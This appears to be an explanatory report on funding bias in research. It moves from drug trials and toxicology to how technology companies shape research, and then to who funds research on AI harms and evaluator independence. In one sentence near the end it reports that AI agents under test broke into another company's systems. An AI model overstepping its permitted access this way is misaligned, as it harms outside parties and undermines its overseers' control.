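*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same pairs of drugs to address the possibility that companies simply have better drugs to test or are good at guessing which ones will succeed. For example, Wyeth launched the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

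Oostrom gathered 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. For example, in trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its maker, 47% of patients on the drug responded to treatment, compared with 31% of those on a placebo, an advantage of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, an advantage of 2 points. The difference of 14 points is the estimated effect of sponsorship. Across all the drug pairs, sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations to a drug's reported advantage over its competitors in the trial, about half the average advantage of 0.35.

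The objection was partly true. Companies do fund trials of more effective drugs and choose weaker drugs to compare them with, but the effect of sponsorship remained after Oostrom accounted for both. The effect was also larger between trials with different industry sponsors (83% of the average advantage) than between industry trials and trials that no company had sponsored (39%). One would expect this if money is the cause, because two rival companies want opposite results.

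The finding comes mainly from antidepressant trials, and the antipsychotic trials alone showed no significant effect. Sponsorship was also not random. Sponsored trials tended to take place about four years earlier, although adjusting for a drug's age lowered the estimate only to 0.14. Oostrom attributes most of the effect to trials that companies never published, and found that it shrank after 2005, when leading journals began requiring advance registration of trials.

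*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with an industry sponsor. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry alone had funded and 80% of those where it had shared the cost. Both figures are high, but there was no group without industry money to compare them with.

All of this evidence is about whether drugs work, where the company needs a positive result. In a study of harm, the company hopes for a negative result, which can come from a study too weak to detect harm as easily as from a safe product.

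### Studies of harm

The comparisons in research on harm are mostly older and smaller, with more dramatic results. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles. *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (vom Saal and Hughes, 2005) counted animal experiments on low doses of the chemical, which is in many plastics. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) covered soft drinks, juice and milk, and *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) covered meat. *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) reviewed laboratory experiments that exposed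 volunteers to the kind of radiation mobile phones emit.

The table shows how often each group of studies came out in a way that suited the industry.

| Subject | Outcome that suits the industry | With industry funding or ties | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive smoking (reviews) | Concludes it is not harmful | 94% of 31 | 13% of 75 |
| Bisphenol A (animal experiments) | No significant low-dose effect | 100% of 11 | 10% of 104 |
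| Soft drinks, juice and milk (experiments) | No unfavourable conclusion | 100% of 16 | 63% of 19 |
| Meat (all study types) | Favourable conclusion | 69% of 78 | 9% of 323 |
| Mobile phones (experiments) | No significant effect | 67% of 12 | 18% of 11 |

Press reports tend to make these gaps sound even bigger. The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* states that authors with tobacco ties were "88 times more likely" to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. Articles by these authors reached that conclusion 94% of the time, about seven times the 13% for other articles. The figure of 88 is an odds ratio, which divides the odds in one group (29 to 2) by the odds in the other (10 to 65), here with some adjustment for other differences between the articles. Odds ratios become very large when one of the shares is close to 0% or 100%. Teimouri and colleagues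 make the same mistake when they write that studies with industry ties were 16 times more likely to be favourable, since the shares differ by a factor of eight.

Passive smoking is the most convincing of the five cases. The reviewers could all read the same published research, so differences between experiments do not explain why they disagreed. Later evidence also showed that the reviewers with tobacco ties were wrong. Still, tobacco companies may have recruited scientists who already doubted the harm, in which case the money affected who wrote reviews more than what any of them believed. Three-quarters of the reviews did not disclose who had paid for them, so readers usually had no way of knowing.

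The studies of bisphenol A have the most lopsided numbers but support the weakest inference. According to a paper by vom Saal and Hughes, quoted on the blog Effect Measure (2005), 94 of 104 government-funded studies found effects at low doses, and none of the 11 industry-funded ones did. Vom Saal and Hughes were parties to the dispute and wrote the paper to rebut a Harvard Center for Risk Analysis report that had called the evidence for low-dose effects "very weak". They point out in *Bisphenol A* (2006) that the American Plastics Council had paid for that report, which covered only 19 of the available studies.

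The two groups of experiments also measured different things. *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation*, a defence of the kind of test that regulators specify, objects that the low-dose effects came from unvalidated measurements and that most of those experiments gave the chemical in irrelevant ways, such as through injections or pumps under the skin. But *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* argues that regulators declared bisphenol A safe based mainly on a few industry-funded studies, when there were about 700 articles on the chemical. Both objections could be right, because official tests might miss subtle effects and exploratory ones might raise false alarms. Scientists had still not settled the matter in 2024, when Leist, Buettner and colleagues, in *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol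 A*, called for criteria to decide which studies should count.

Lesser and colleagues took more care to keep their own opinions out of the results. The people who judged each article's conclusions did not know who had paid for it, and the person who classified the sponsors did not know the conclusions. But their sample was small. Only 111 of the 206 articles named a funder, and the striking result comes from 35 experiments. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, reports that none of the 16 industry-funded experiments reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the other 19. If two of the 16 had reached an unfavourable conclusion, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

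The meat review does not have this problem, because it covers 500 studies published between 2014 and 2023. Teimouri and colleagues counted a study as having an industry tie if the meat industry had funded it or employed one of its authors, or if an author declared a related conflict of interest. All 16 studies with an author from the industry were favourable. Studies with ties scored lower on a quality checklist (61% against 80%), partly because more of them were experiments, which tended to score badly whoever funded them. After adjustment for both quality and study design, the odds ratio was still 16. But the adjustment did not cover which health effect a study examined, and meat could do well in a short trial of nutrition but badly in a long study of cancer.

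Another 99 meat studies had unclear industry ties, and 23% of these were favourable, a share between those of the other two groups. Some of them probably had undeclared industry funding. Even among the 63 studies that acknowledged funding from the meat industry, only 33 declared a conflict of interest.

The mobile phone experiments were small, with a median of 20 volunteers. An "effect" in them meant any statistically significant change, such as a difference in brain waves, whether or not it was harmful. Here too, the funders were interested in different questions. None of the 12 experiments funded by industry alone tested volunteers' memory, attention or other cognitive skills, while 19 of the other 47 did. Experiments that industry funded jointly with public bodies or charities were the best in quality, and they found effects almost as often as those with no industry money (71% against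 82%).

### Studies that found no sponsor effect

Several recent comparisons found no significant link between sponsorship and positive results. They include *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain* (Rufato, Prado and colleagues, 2026), which examined 430 trials of painkillers after the removal of wisdom teeth; *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, on hand surgery; and *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, on 67 trials of additives in infant formula.

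The reviews of hand surgery and infant formula studies are weak evidence against sponsorship bias. Both found about the same difference as other reviews, but their samples were too small to distinguish it from chance. In hand surgery, 46.9% of industry-funded trials had a positive main result, compared with 37.3% of unfunded ones, a ratio of 1.26. In infant formula, the figures were 32 out of 40 and 7 out of 11, also a ratio of 1.26. Cochrane's estimate was 1.27.

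Rufato and colleagues go too far when they write of an "absence" of sponsorship bias in dental trials. Of the sponsored trials, 87% had a positive result, compared with 78% of the unsponsored ones, a ratio of 1.13. Because 78% is so high, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.29 even if every sponsored trial had had a positive result. The published test also compared four groups, including the 42% of trials that had not reported their funding, which left it less able to detect a difference between sponsored and unsponsored trials. When those two groups are compared directly, the difference is on the border of statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.05).

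But the remaining gap might have causes other than bias. The sponsored dental trials had a median of 199 patients, compared with 60 for the unsponsored ones, and larger trials are better at detecting that a drug works. The sponsored trials also used a placebo more often, which is easier to beat than another painkiller. Among the registered trials, about the same share of each group changed their outcomes between registration and publication (10 of 24 sponsored, 12 of 31 unsponsored).

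If companies were nudging disappointing results past the usual threshold for statistical significance, we would expect a suspicious number to land just beyond it. In *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani looked for such a cluster among drug trial results in the main American registry and did not find one, which is also reassuring. Most sponsored trials are competent and honest, but the published collection of them favours the sponsor.

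### Bias in the comparison group

All these comparisons use studies without industry money as the baseline, but those studies are not necessarily correct. Huss and colleagues admit that they cannot tell which type of funding produces the most accurate results. They suggest that public agencies and charities might be more likely to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda, who might then overestimate the effects of phones.

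Some arithmetic on their data suggests that neither group is a safe baseline. By convention, a result is significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. If phones do nothing, a study that measures ten unrelated outcomes still has a 40% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The publicly funded experiments reported a median of ten outcomes, and 82% of them had a significant result. That could mean that phones have real effects, or that researchers were keen to report some. The industry-funded experiments reported a median of 17.5 outcomes, which would give a 59% chance of at least one significant result by chance, yet only 33% had one. Real outcomes overlap, which lowers both the 40% and 59% figures, and there were only 12 industry experiments. Still, 33% looks low whether or not phones affect the brain.

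Lesser and colleagues argue that financial biases matter more than others because the others tend to cancel out. Some scientists build careers on a theory and others on refuting it, but a company's funding always favors the same side. This seems right about personal rivalries but is less convincing for a bias that a whole profession shares, and academic researchers in every field have a reason to prefer finding an effect to finding none. Oostrom notes that in a comparison of two drugs, this preference would apply equally to both. In research on harm, however, finding an effect usually means finding harm, so the academic's incentive is the opposite of the company's. The gap between industry-funded and academic findings may therefore be the sum of two biases, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to industry.

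Differences between research groups' findings can also have as much to do with method as with money. *Comment on Choi et al. Cellular Phone Use and Risk of Tumors* (Brzozek, Abramson and colleagues, 2021) discusses a review that sorted studies of phones and tumours by who had done them. One group's studies gave an odds ratio of 1.15, meaning slightly more tumours among phone users. Studies from a large international project gave 0.81, and the rest gave 1.02. Few people would take 0.81 to mean that phones prevent tumours, so the project's methods probably lowered the figure.

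Finding out which side was wrong requires waiting for much better evidence. That evidence went against the industry on lead and passive smoking. But those cases are famous because the industry lost, so they are a poor guide to how often a company that disputes a harm turns out to be right.

### What to expect in a new field

The safest prediction about funding bias in research on AI harms is that it will favour developers. In nearly every field that researchers have examined, industry-funded studies came out more favourable to industry, even in the reviews that reported no effect of funding.

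The size of the gap is harder to predict, but it tends to be larger where researchers have more choices. Clinical trials leave fairly little to choose, since they compare set treatments on an outcome such as a depression score, and most of their ratios are between 1.1 and 1.3. The gaps are several times larger for literature reviews and animal toxicology, where the researcher decides which studies to count or what to measure. Research on AI harms has few agreed outcomes, so reviews and toxicology are probably a better guide to it than trials. This is a guess from a handful of fields, and in some of them the two sets of researchers were asking different questions.

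Measuring funding bias in AI research first requires knowing who paid for each study. Funding information was missing from 37% of the phone experiments and 42% of the dental trials. Papers that name a sponsor often don't explain its role. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, only 20 of 95 industry-funded statin trials described what the sponsor had done. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, had to infer conflicts from authors' affiliations because the main language processing conferences do not require authors to declare them. They found at least one industry author on 27.65% of 58,687 papers, but did not test whether those papers reached different findings.

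Readers cannot work out from the literature how much to discount a particular study. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a product is harmful, and would restrict it if the chance were above 12%. Suppose also that independent studies clear 90% of harmless products and 40% of harmful ones, while makers' studies clear 98% and 70%. If an independent study clears the product, the chance of harm falls to 10% and the product can be sold. If the maker's study clears it, the chance falls only to 15% and the product stays restricted. A maker's study that finds harm deserves more weight than an independent one, because it raises the chance to 79% rather than 60%.

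Those four rates are invented, and nobody can calculate the real ones without knowing which products were harmful. Passive smoking is the only case in the table where we know half of the answer, which is how often reviews cleared a harmful product. Authors with tobacco ties cleared it in 29 of 31 reviews. Even if they would also have cleared every harmless product, a regulator who initially thought harm was 20% likely should have gone no lower than 19% after reading one of their reviews.

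## How can funding tilt a field when every study is honest?

In the Cochrane review, industry-funded drug trials were about as careful as others but favoured the sponsor's product more often. A funder can get this result even when every study is honest and sound, by influencing which studies are done and which ones officials hear about. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies do this, mostly with examples from social media.

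### Inside the company

The simplest way is to keep an unwelcome result private. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including those using its virtual reality headsets. They also said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, such as how children used the headsets. Meta replied that if any data was deleted, it was to protect minors' privacy. If the employees are right, the lawyers' advice matters more than any deletions, because nobody can leak or subpoena data that researchers never collected.

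A company can also publish only its successes. Facebook employees reported in 2023 that hate speech fell substantially after the company banned several key accounts at once. But Facebook banned them during a surge in hate speech at the time of the 2020 protests, and hate speech then declined on every platform, so almost anything the company did at the peak would have appeared to work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by Facebook on a measure that failed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the bans were the company's first attempt or the first one that seemed to succeed.

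Researchers can also choose a design that is unlikely to detect harm. In many experiments, they ask people to leave a platform for a few weeks and then look for improvements. If depression or polarisation builds up over years of use, it may not go away in that time, and the researchers will find no improvement.

The choice of statistical test matters too. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, a Meta study of benefits to well-being used a threshold of *p* < 0.1, which counts a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time. Studies of the platform's possible harms during the 2020 election used stricter tests, which corrected for the number of outcomes measured. One of them found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left Facebook, with a *p* value of 0.015. The correction raised this to 0.076, which the researchers treated as not significant,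 although it would have met the threshold used in the well-being study.

This example is less damning than it looks, because the well-being paper dates from 2010 and the election paper from 2024, they have different authors, and social scientists became much stricter about statistics in between. Correcting for multiple outcomes is also good practice. But anyone who counts the significant findings will still include benefits that passed the weaker test and leave out an effect on voting that failed the stricter one.

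### Choosing the researchers

Companies also fund academics, whose work looks more independent. Industrial selection means shaping a field by funding honest researchers whose methods or topics already suit the funder. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, by the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017), illustrates this with a medical disaster.

In the late 1970s some cardiologists hoped drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned the drugs might sometimes threaten patients' lives. His group tested them by counting deaths, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic, judged a drug by whether it suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

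Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published many papers and chaired a conference that the manufacturers had convened on how the US regulator should evaluate such drugs. His way of measuring success became the default, even among researchers with no industry money. In 1989, a randomised trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

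Morganroth published the same views before and after the companies began paying him. The money may still have affected researchers unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which it could not. Twenty researchers decide whether to give patients a drug or withhold it. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, but the researchers don't know this. In each round, every researcher runs trials of whichever option they think is better. They then use their own results, and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, to update their beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

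The researchers define success in different ways, so one might see the drug work 49% of the time and another 42%. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and their replacement copies the method of an existing researcher, most often one who runs a lot of trials. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin (three percentage points in the main simulation), which lets them run more trials.

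The more the company spent, the less often the researchers settled on withholding the drug. Funded researchers produced more of the evidence that others relied on, and more newcomers copied their methods. When all the researchers used the same method, the company could not select among them by method, and this effect disappeared.

Holman and Bruner then added a public agency that funded the most productive researchers. This made matters worse, since some of them were productive only because of the company. The agency improved matters considerably if it ignored industry-funded trials when judging productivity.

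In the model, the company knows each researcher's bias exactly. That is unrealistic, but a researcher's publications give a company a fair guide to that bias, and Morganroth had published his approach by 1978. A more important simplification is that the researchers never allow for the biases in one another's methods.

Suppose a harm is real, and method A detects it 80% of the time while method B detects it 20% of the time. Five studies with each method will on average produce four positive results from A and one from B, so half of the ten studies find harm. If a funder who prefers method B triples the number of B studies to 15, the expected number of positive results from B rises to three, for a total of seven in 20 studies. The expected share of studies that find harm falls from 50% to 35%, even though every study is honest.

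The extra studies only mislead people who count all studies equally. If each method gives a false alarm 5% of the time when a product is harmless, twenty studies of a harmless product would produce one positive result on average, so seven positive results are strong evidence of harm. A reader who knew these rates should be more worried after the extra studies than before. In a real dispute, though, nobody knows the rates, and the two sides are usually arguing about which method to trust. A reviewer can at least report the results for each method separately, because the share of B studies that find harm should stay near 20% however many the funder pays for.

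### Paying for true research on something else

*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) examines companies that fund or promote accurate research on other causes of the harm their product does. Coca-Cola, for example, has spent heavily on research into exercise and obesity. Its critics worry that this research shifts the blame from sugary drinks to inactivity, though they do not say the research is wrong. Rival industries can also do this to each other. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry funded research on fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy organisations funded research on sugar and heart disease.

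O'Connor and Freeborn use a simple model to show how distraction affects even a perfectly rational reader. The reader starts 60% sure that sugary drinks are causing obesity to rise and 40% sure that inactivity is. The chance of a rise in obesity is 10% if neither is a cause, 80% if one is and 90% if both are. When the reader learns that obesity has risen, the probability that drinks are a cause goes up to 77%. Then good research establishes that inactivity is a cause. This explains much of the rise, so the probability for drinks drops to 63%, although nobody has produced new evidence about drinks.

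The size of the drop depends on how unsure the reader was at the start. With the same figures, someone who began 95% sure about the drinks would go from 98% to 96%. Distraction should therefore work best for new products, before there is much direct evidence about them. The reader in the model is right to settle on 63% given what they know, but the company chose which cause they would learn about.

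The obvious way for a technology company to draw attention away from its products is to fund research on how its users behave. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It found that 49% had at least one author with an industry tie, meaning recent funding from, employment by or collaboration with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. That pattern fits the distraction account, but the data can't settle whether the companies changed what researchers studied or picked researchers whose interests already suited them.

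### Passing on other people's results

A company can mislead officials without funding any research. In 1954 a committee set up by American tobacco companies sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner modelled this tactic, which they call selective sharing, in *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018).

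In the simulation, scientists compare an old treatment, which everyone knows works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. Each scientist starts with a random level of confidence in the new treatment and tests it if they think it is probably better. They update their confidence with Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of their contacts. The policymakers run no tests. They start out doubting the new treatment and update in the same way on results from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees all the scientists' results and sends the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

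In many runs, the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite, even though every result they had received was real.

This works because small studies often give the wrong result by chance. A study of 10 patients has a 26% chance of showing the new treatment succeeding less than half the time, so 20 such studies would give the propagandist about five results to forward. With 100 patients per study, the chance falls to 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, and when the scientists spent a fixed budget on a few large studies instead of many small ones.

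Weatherall and colleagues also consider a propagandist that runs honest experiments but publishes only the convenient results. Suppose it can afford to treat 1,000 patients. A single large study would almost certainly favour the new treatment, leaving the propagandist with no convenient result to publish. But if it counts each patient as a separate study, it can publish about 450 failures and no successes.

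The policymakers in this model gullibly treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample, whereas a real official would presumably discount a pamphlet from a tobacco company. Weatherall and colleagues accept this and suggest studying more suspicious readers. But officials can discount a selection only if they know who made it.

### What the usual safeguards catch

Journals' main safeguards are having authors disclose their industry ties, preregister their studies (publish their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance) and share their data. These do little about industrial selection or distraction.

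| Mechanism | Disclosure | Preregistration | Open data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burying internal results | No help | Helps only if companies must register every study | No help |
| Publishing selectively | Readers know to be careful | Helps if it is compulsory | Little help |
| Choosing a design that misses harm | Readers know to be careful | Prevents quiet changes, but not a weak plan | Others can reanalyse whatever the company measured |
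| Industrial selection | Readers can see who took the money | No help | No help |
| Distraction | Readers can see who paid | No help | No help |

The first problem with disclosure is that many people don't do it. In the 2026 study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 49% of the papers had an industry connection, but only 20% mentioned one anywhere. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had an industry tie. Among papers whose academic editor the team could identify, about a third had been handled by an editor with industry ties, and none of those papers mentioned the editor's ties.

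The definition of a tie is broad. A large team counts as having one if a single member has recently written a paper with a Google employee, and only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any tie. But the search also missed many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records had captured only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those editors.

Disclosure is also patchy in debates about AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points to an article on AI policy in which five of the 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had undisclosed affiliations with companies that regulation might affect.

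Even complete disclosure would not have revealed what went wrong with the heart drugs. Morganroth could have declared every payment and truthfully added that he had held the same views before he was paid.

Preregistration has a better record, since the sponsorship effect in the drug trials Oostrom studied shrank after leading journals began to require it. Journals that publish research on technology usually don't require it, and a company can analyse its own data privately before it registers a study. Preregistration also doesn't fix a poor choice of outcome, because researchers can register a poor measure and follow the plan exactly. Twitter researchers tested whether fact-checking notes written by users reduced the spread of false posts, but they measured sharing only after a note had appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened.

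The value of open data depends on what the company releases. Platforms' terms typically require researchers to delete any post that the platform itself has removed, so the remaining data understate how much harmful content there was. These terms also often forbid independent researchers from sharing their data. A journal that rewards open data may therefore favour the company's own studies.

### Research that would not otherwise exist

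Defenders of industry funding can reply that it pays for good research nobody else could do. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) came from a collaboration between Meta and academics during the 2020 US election. The researchers cut 23,377 Facebook users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight preregistered outcomes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. No university could have run this experiment alone, and it is much better evidence about echo chambers than a survey would have been.

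Meta had to approve the study's design, which the project's independent observer called "independence by permission". Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that the paper disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan. They object more strongly to the 63 temporary measures against harmful content that Meta introduced during the study period, which came to light only later. They compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

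The comparison is slightly overstated. If the measures applied to everyone, both groups in the experiment saw the cleaner version of Facebook, so the difference between them is still a fair estimate for that period, though it may not apply at other times.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want an "absolute firewall" between industry and academia. The heart drug case supports this position, because industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. But good industry-funded studies rebalance a field only if they use the methods that industry would rather avoid. In the example with methods A and B, bringing the share of positive results back to 50% would take ten more A studies, which the funder has no reason to pay for.

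## How much of the research on AI harms do developers fund?

The larger the share of a field's research a company funds, the more power it has to tilt that research. For AI, the available figures range from about a tenth to well over half, depending on whether one counts acknowledged grants, authors' employers, or the companies where donors made their fortunes. None of these figures includes what developers spend on their own safety teams, which may be the largest item.

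### Papers and their authors

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) provides the best count of direct funding, covering 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of the papers acknowledged industry funding, 51% acknowledged only public or non-profit funders, and the rest named no funder. Industry's share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. If acknowledged grants are the right measure, developers fund far less than half of AI research.

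But the 10% is a minimum. Authors sometimes omit a funder, and they may not think of free access to a company's models or computing power as funding. A company's own researchers also have little reason to list their employer as a funder. Bosten and Kleinberg went by authors' employers instead, and found that 32% of papers at ACL and 35% at EMNLP, the two main language processing conferences, had at least one author from a company. Gnewuch and Ruas found industry funding on only 11% of papers at the same conferences. The first study covers 2000 to 2024 and the second 2018 to 2022, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because company authors were more common in the later years.

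Counting employers can also overstate industry's role. A paper with one company employee among ten authors counts as an industry paper, and the company might be Uber rather than an AI developer. Only 2.7% of the papers had company employees as their only authors. A university or other institution presumably paid for some of the work on the other papers with an industry author.

Industry's share is larger if papers are weighted by how often other researchers cite them. The median industry-funded paper in Gnewuch and Ruas's data had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding. Industry funded 10% of the papers, but those papers received an estimated 22% of the citations, based on multiplying the average number of citations by the number of papers in each group.

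The data also end in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT, because some of the conference records in Gnewuch and Ruas's database went no further. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were already moving away from conferences. OpenAI, for example, released its GPT-4 technical report on its own website, so a count of conference papers would miss it.

A bigger problem is that both studies cover all AI research, much of which is about making systems work better. Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study, closer to the question, which found that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and societal implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a big technology company. Such ties are a much looser connection than funding.

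Any estimate of developers' share of research on AI harms depends on what counts as such research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, divide the field into AI ethics, which has mostly dealt with injustice and existing harms, and AI safety, which mostly tries to anticipate risks from more capable systems. They collected 1,770 ethics papers from two conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took most of their 1,780 safety papers from a list of organisations and individual researchers. The list includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and two parts of Google, along with universities, non-profits and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The developers' share of these safety papers would therefore partly depend on who was on the list.

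### Money from philanthropists

Grants for AI safety are easier to add up. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money in the field, lists the main philanthropic funders with estimates for 2025 and 2026. The table shows the six largest.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook |
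| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt |

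Including the smaller funds, the total is about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both figures are rough, and they count some money twice where one funder gives to another. The 2026 estimate for Longview doubles what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in grants and planned to give away $1 billion across all its causes, so the $250 million for AI safety is a guess.

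The totals also include a lot of spending on things other than research, such as Coefficient Giving's funding for training programmes, events, media and career advice. The bulletin covers AI safety, so it doesn't show who funds research on discrimination or other present harms.

The bulletin leaves out governments and the developers' own budgets, so it can only show how much developers would have had to spend to fund most of the research. Leaving governments aside, they would have needed to spend more than $550 million on safety research in 2025. At an assumed $1 million a year per researcher, including computing power, that would pay for 550 researchers across all the developers. Companies of this size could easily afford that, but it is hard to tell from outside whether they spent it, or how much of the work was about harm rather than making the product more reliable.

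The answer for 2026 depends on whether the OpenAI Foundation counts as an independent philanthropy or as part of a developer. If it counts as independent, developers would have to spend more than $1.8 billion of their own to outspend philanthropists. If it counts as part of a developer, they would need only about $1.3 billion, because the foundation's $250 million would move from the philanthropists' total to the developers' total.

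### Donors with technology fortunes

About four-fifths of the philanthropic money in 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. The people behind all three built or invested in companies that now develop AI. Moskovitz (Coefficient Giving) co-founded what became Meta, Schmidt ran Google, and Tallinn (Survival and Flourishing Fund) was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google's parent company now owns. Fortune (2020) reported that this investment first made Tallinn worry that AI might destroy humanity.

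Calling this research industry-funded may be misleading, because the developers don't choose who gets these grants and the donors don't always want what the developers want. According to the bulletin, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could cost AI companies a great deal. Ethyl, by contrast, never paid anyone to campaign for restrictions on leaded petrol.

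Donors can be biased too, as Huss and colleagues suspected of charities that fund mobile phone research. A philanthropist convinced that AI could end civilisation might prefer researchers who agree, and might neglect everyday harms.

The small number of donors is also a problem, because a researcher who fell out with them would have trouble replacing their money. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, raised its first $30 million or so from donors including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Fortune (2026) reported that LawZero had the Gates Foundation's backing too by January 2026. Another safety research group, FAR.AI, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million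 in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its principal supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Future donations may depend more directly on the success of AI companies. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, only part of which would go to AI safety. His projection assumed that Anthropic and OpenAI would both list their shares, which Anthropic did in November 2026, according to the Associated Press.

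Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and uses Redwood Research as an example. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate, including Redwood, which is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

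This seems right about the total amount of money, but the threat to any particular investigation is weaker than it sounds. One critical report is unlikely to move a huge company's share price much. Even if it did, the loss would fall on everyone the donors support, not just the group that wrote the report. By contrast, a developer that pays an evaluator directly can cancel that evaluator's contract, as the drug companies did with Winkle.

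### The dispute over independent evaluators

Redwood's position is common among the organisations that test AI models from outside. In 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member research organisations, published an open letter on how embedded evaluators should operate. Embedded evaluators are outside organisations whose staff work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In the letter, the forum asked developers to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent".

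*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's members fail this test. In his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of Guidelight, a forum member, had been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and then ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. A board member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman names a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

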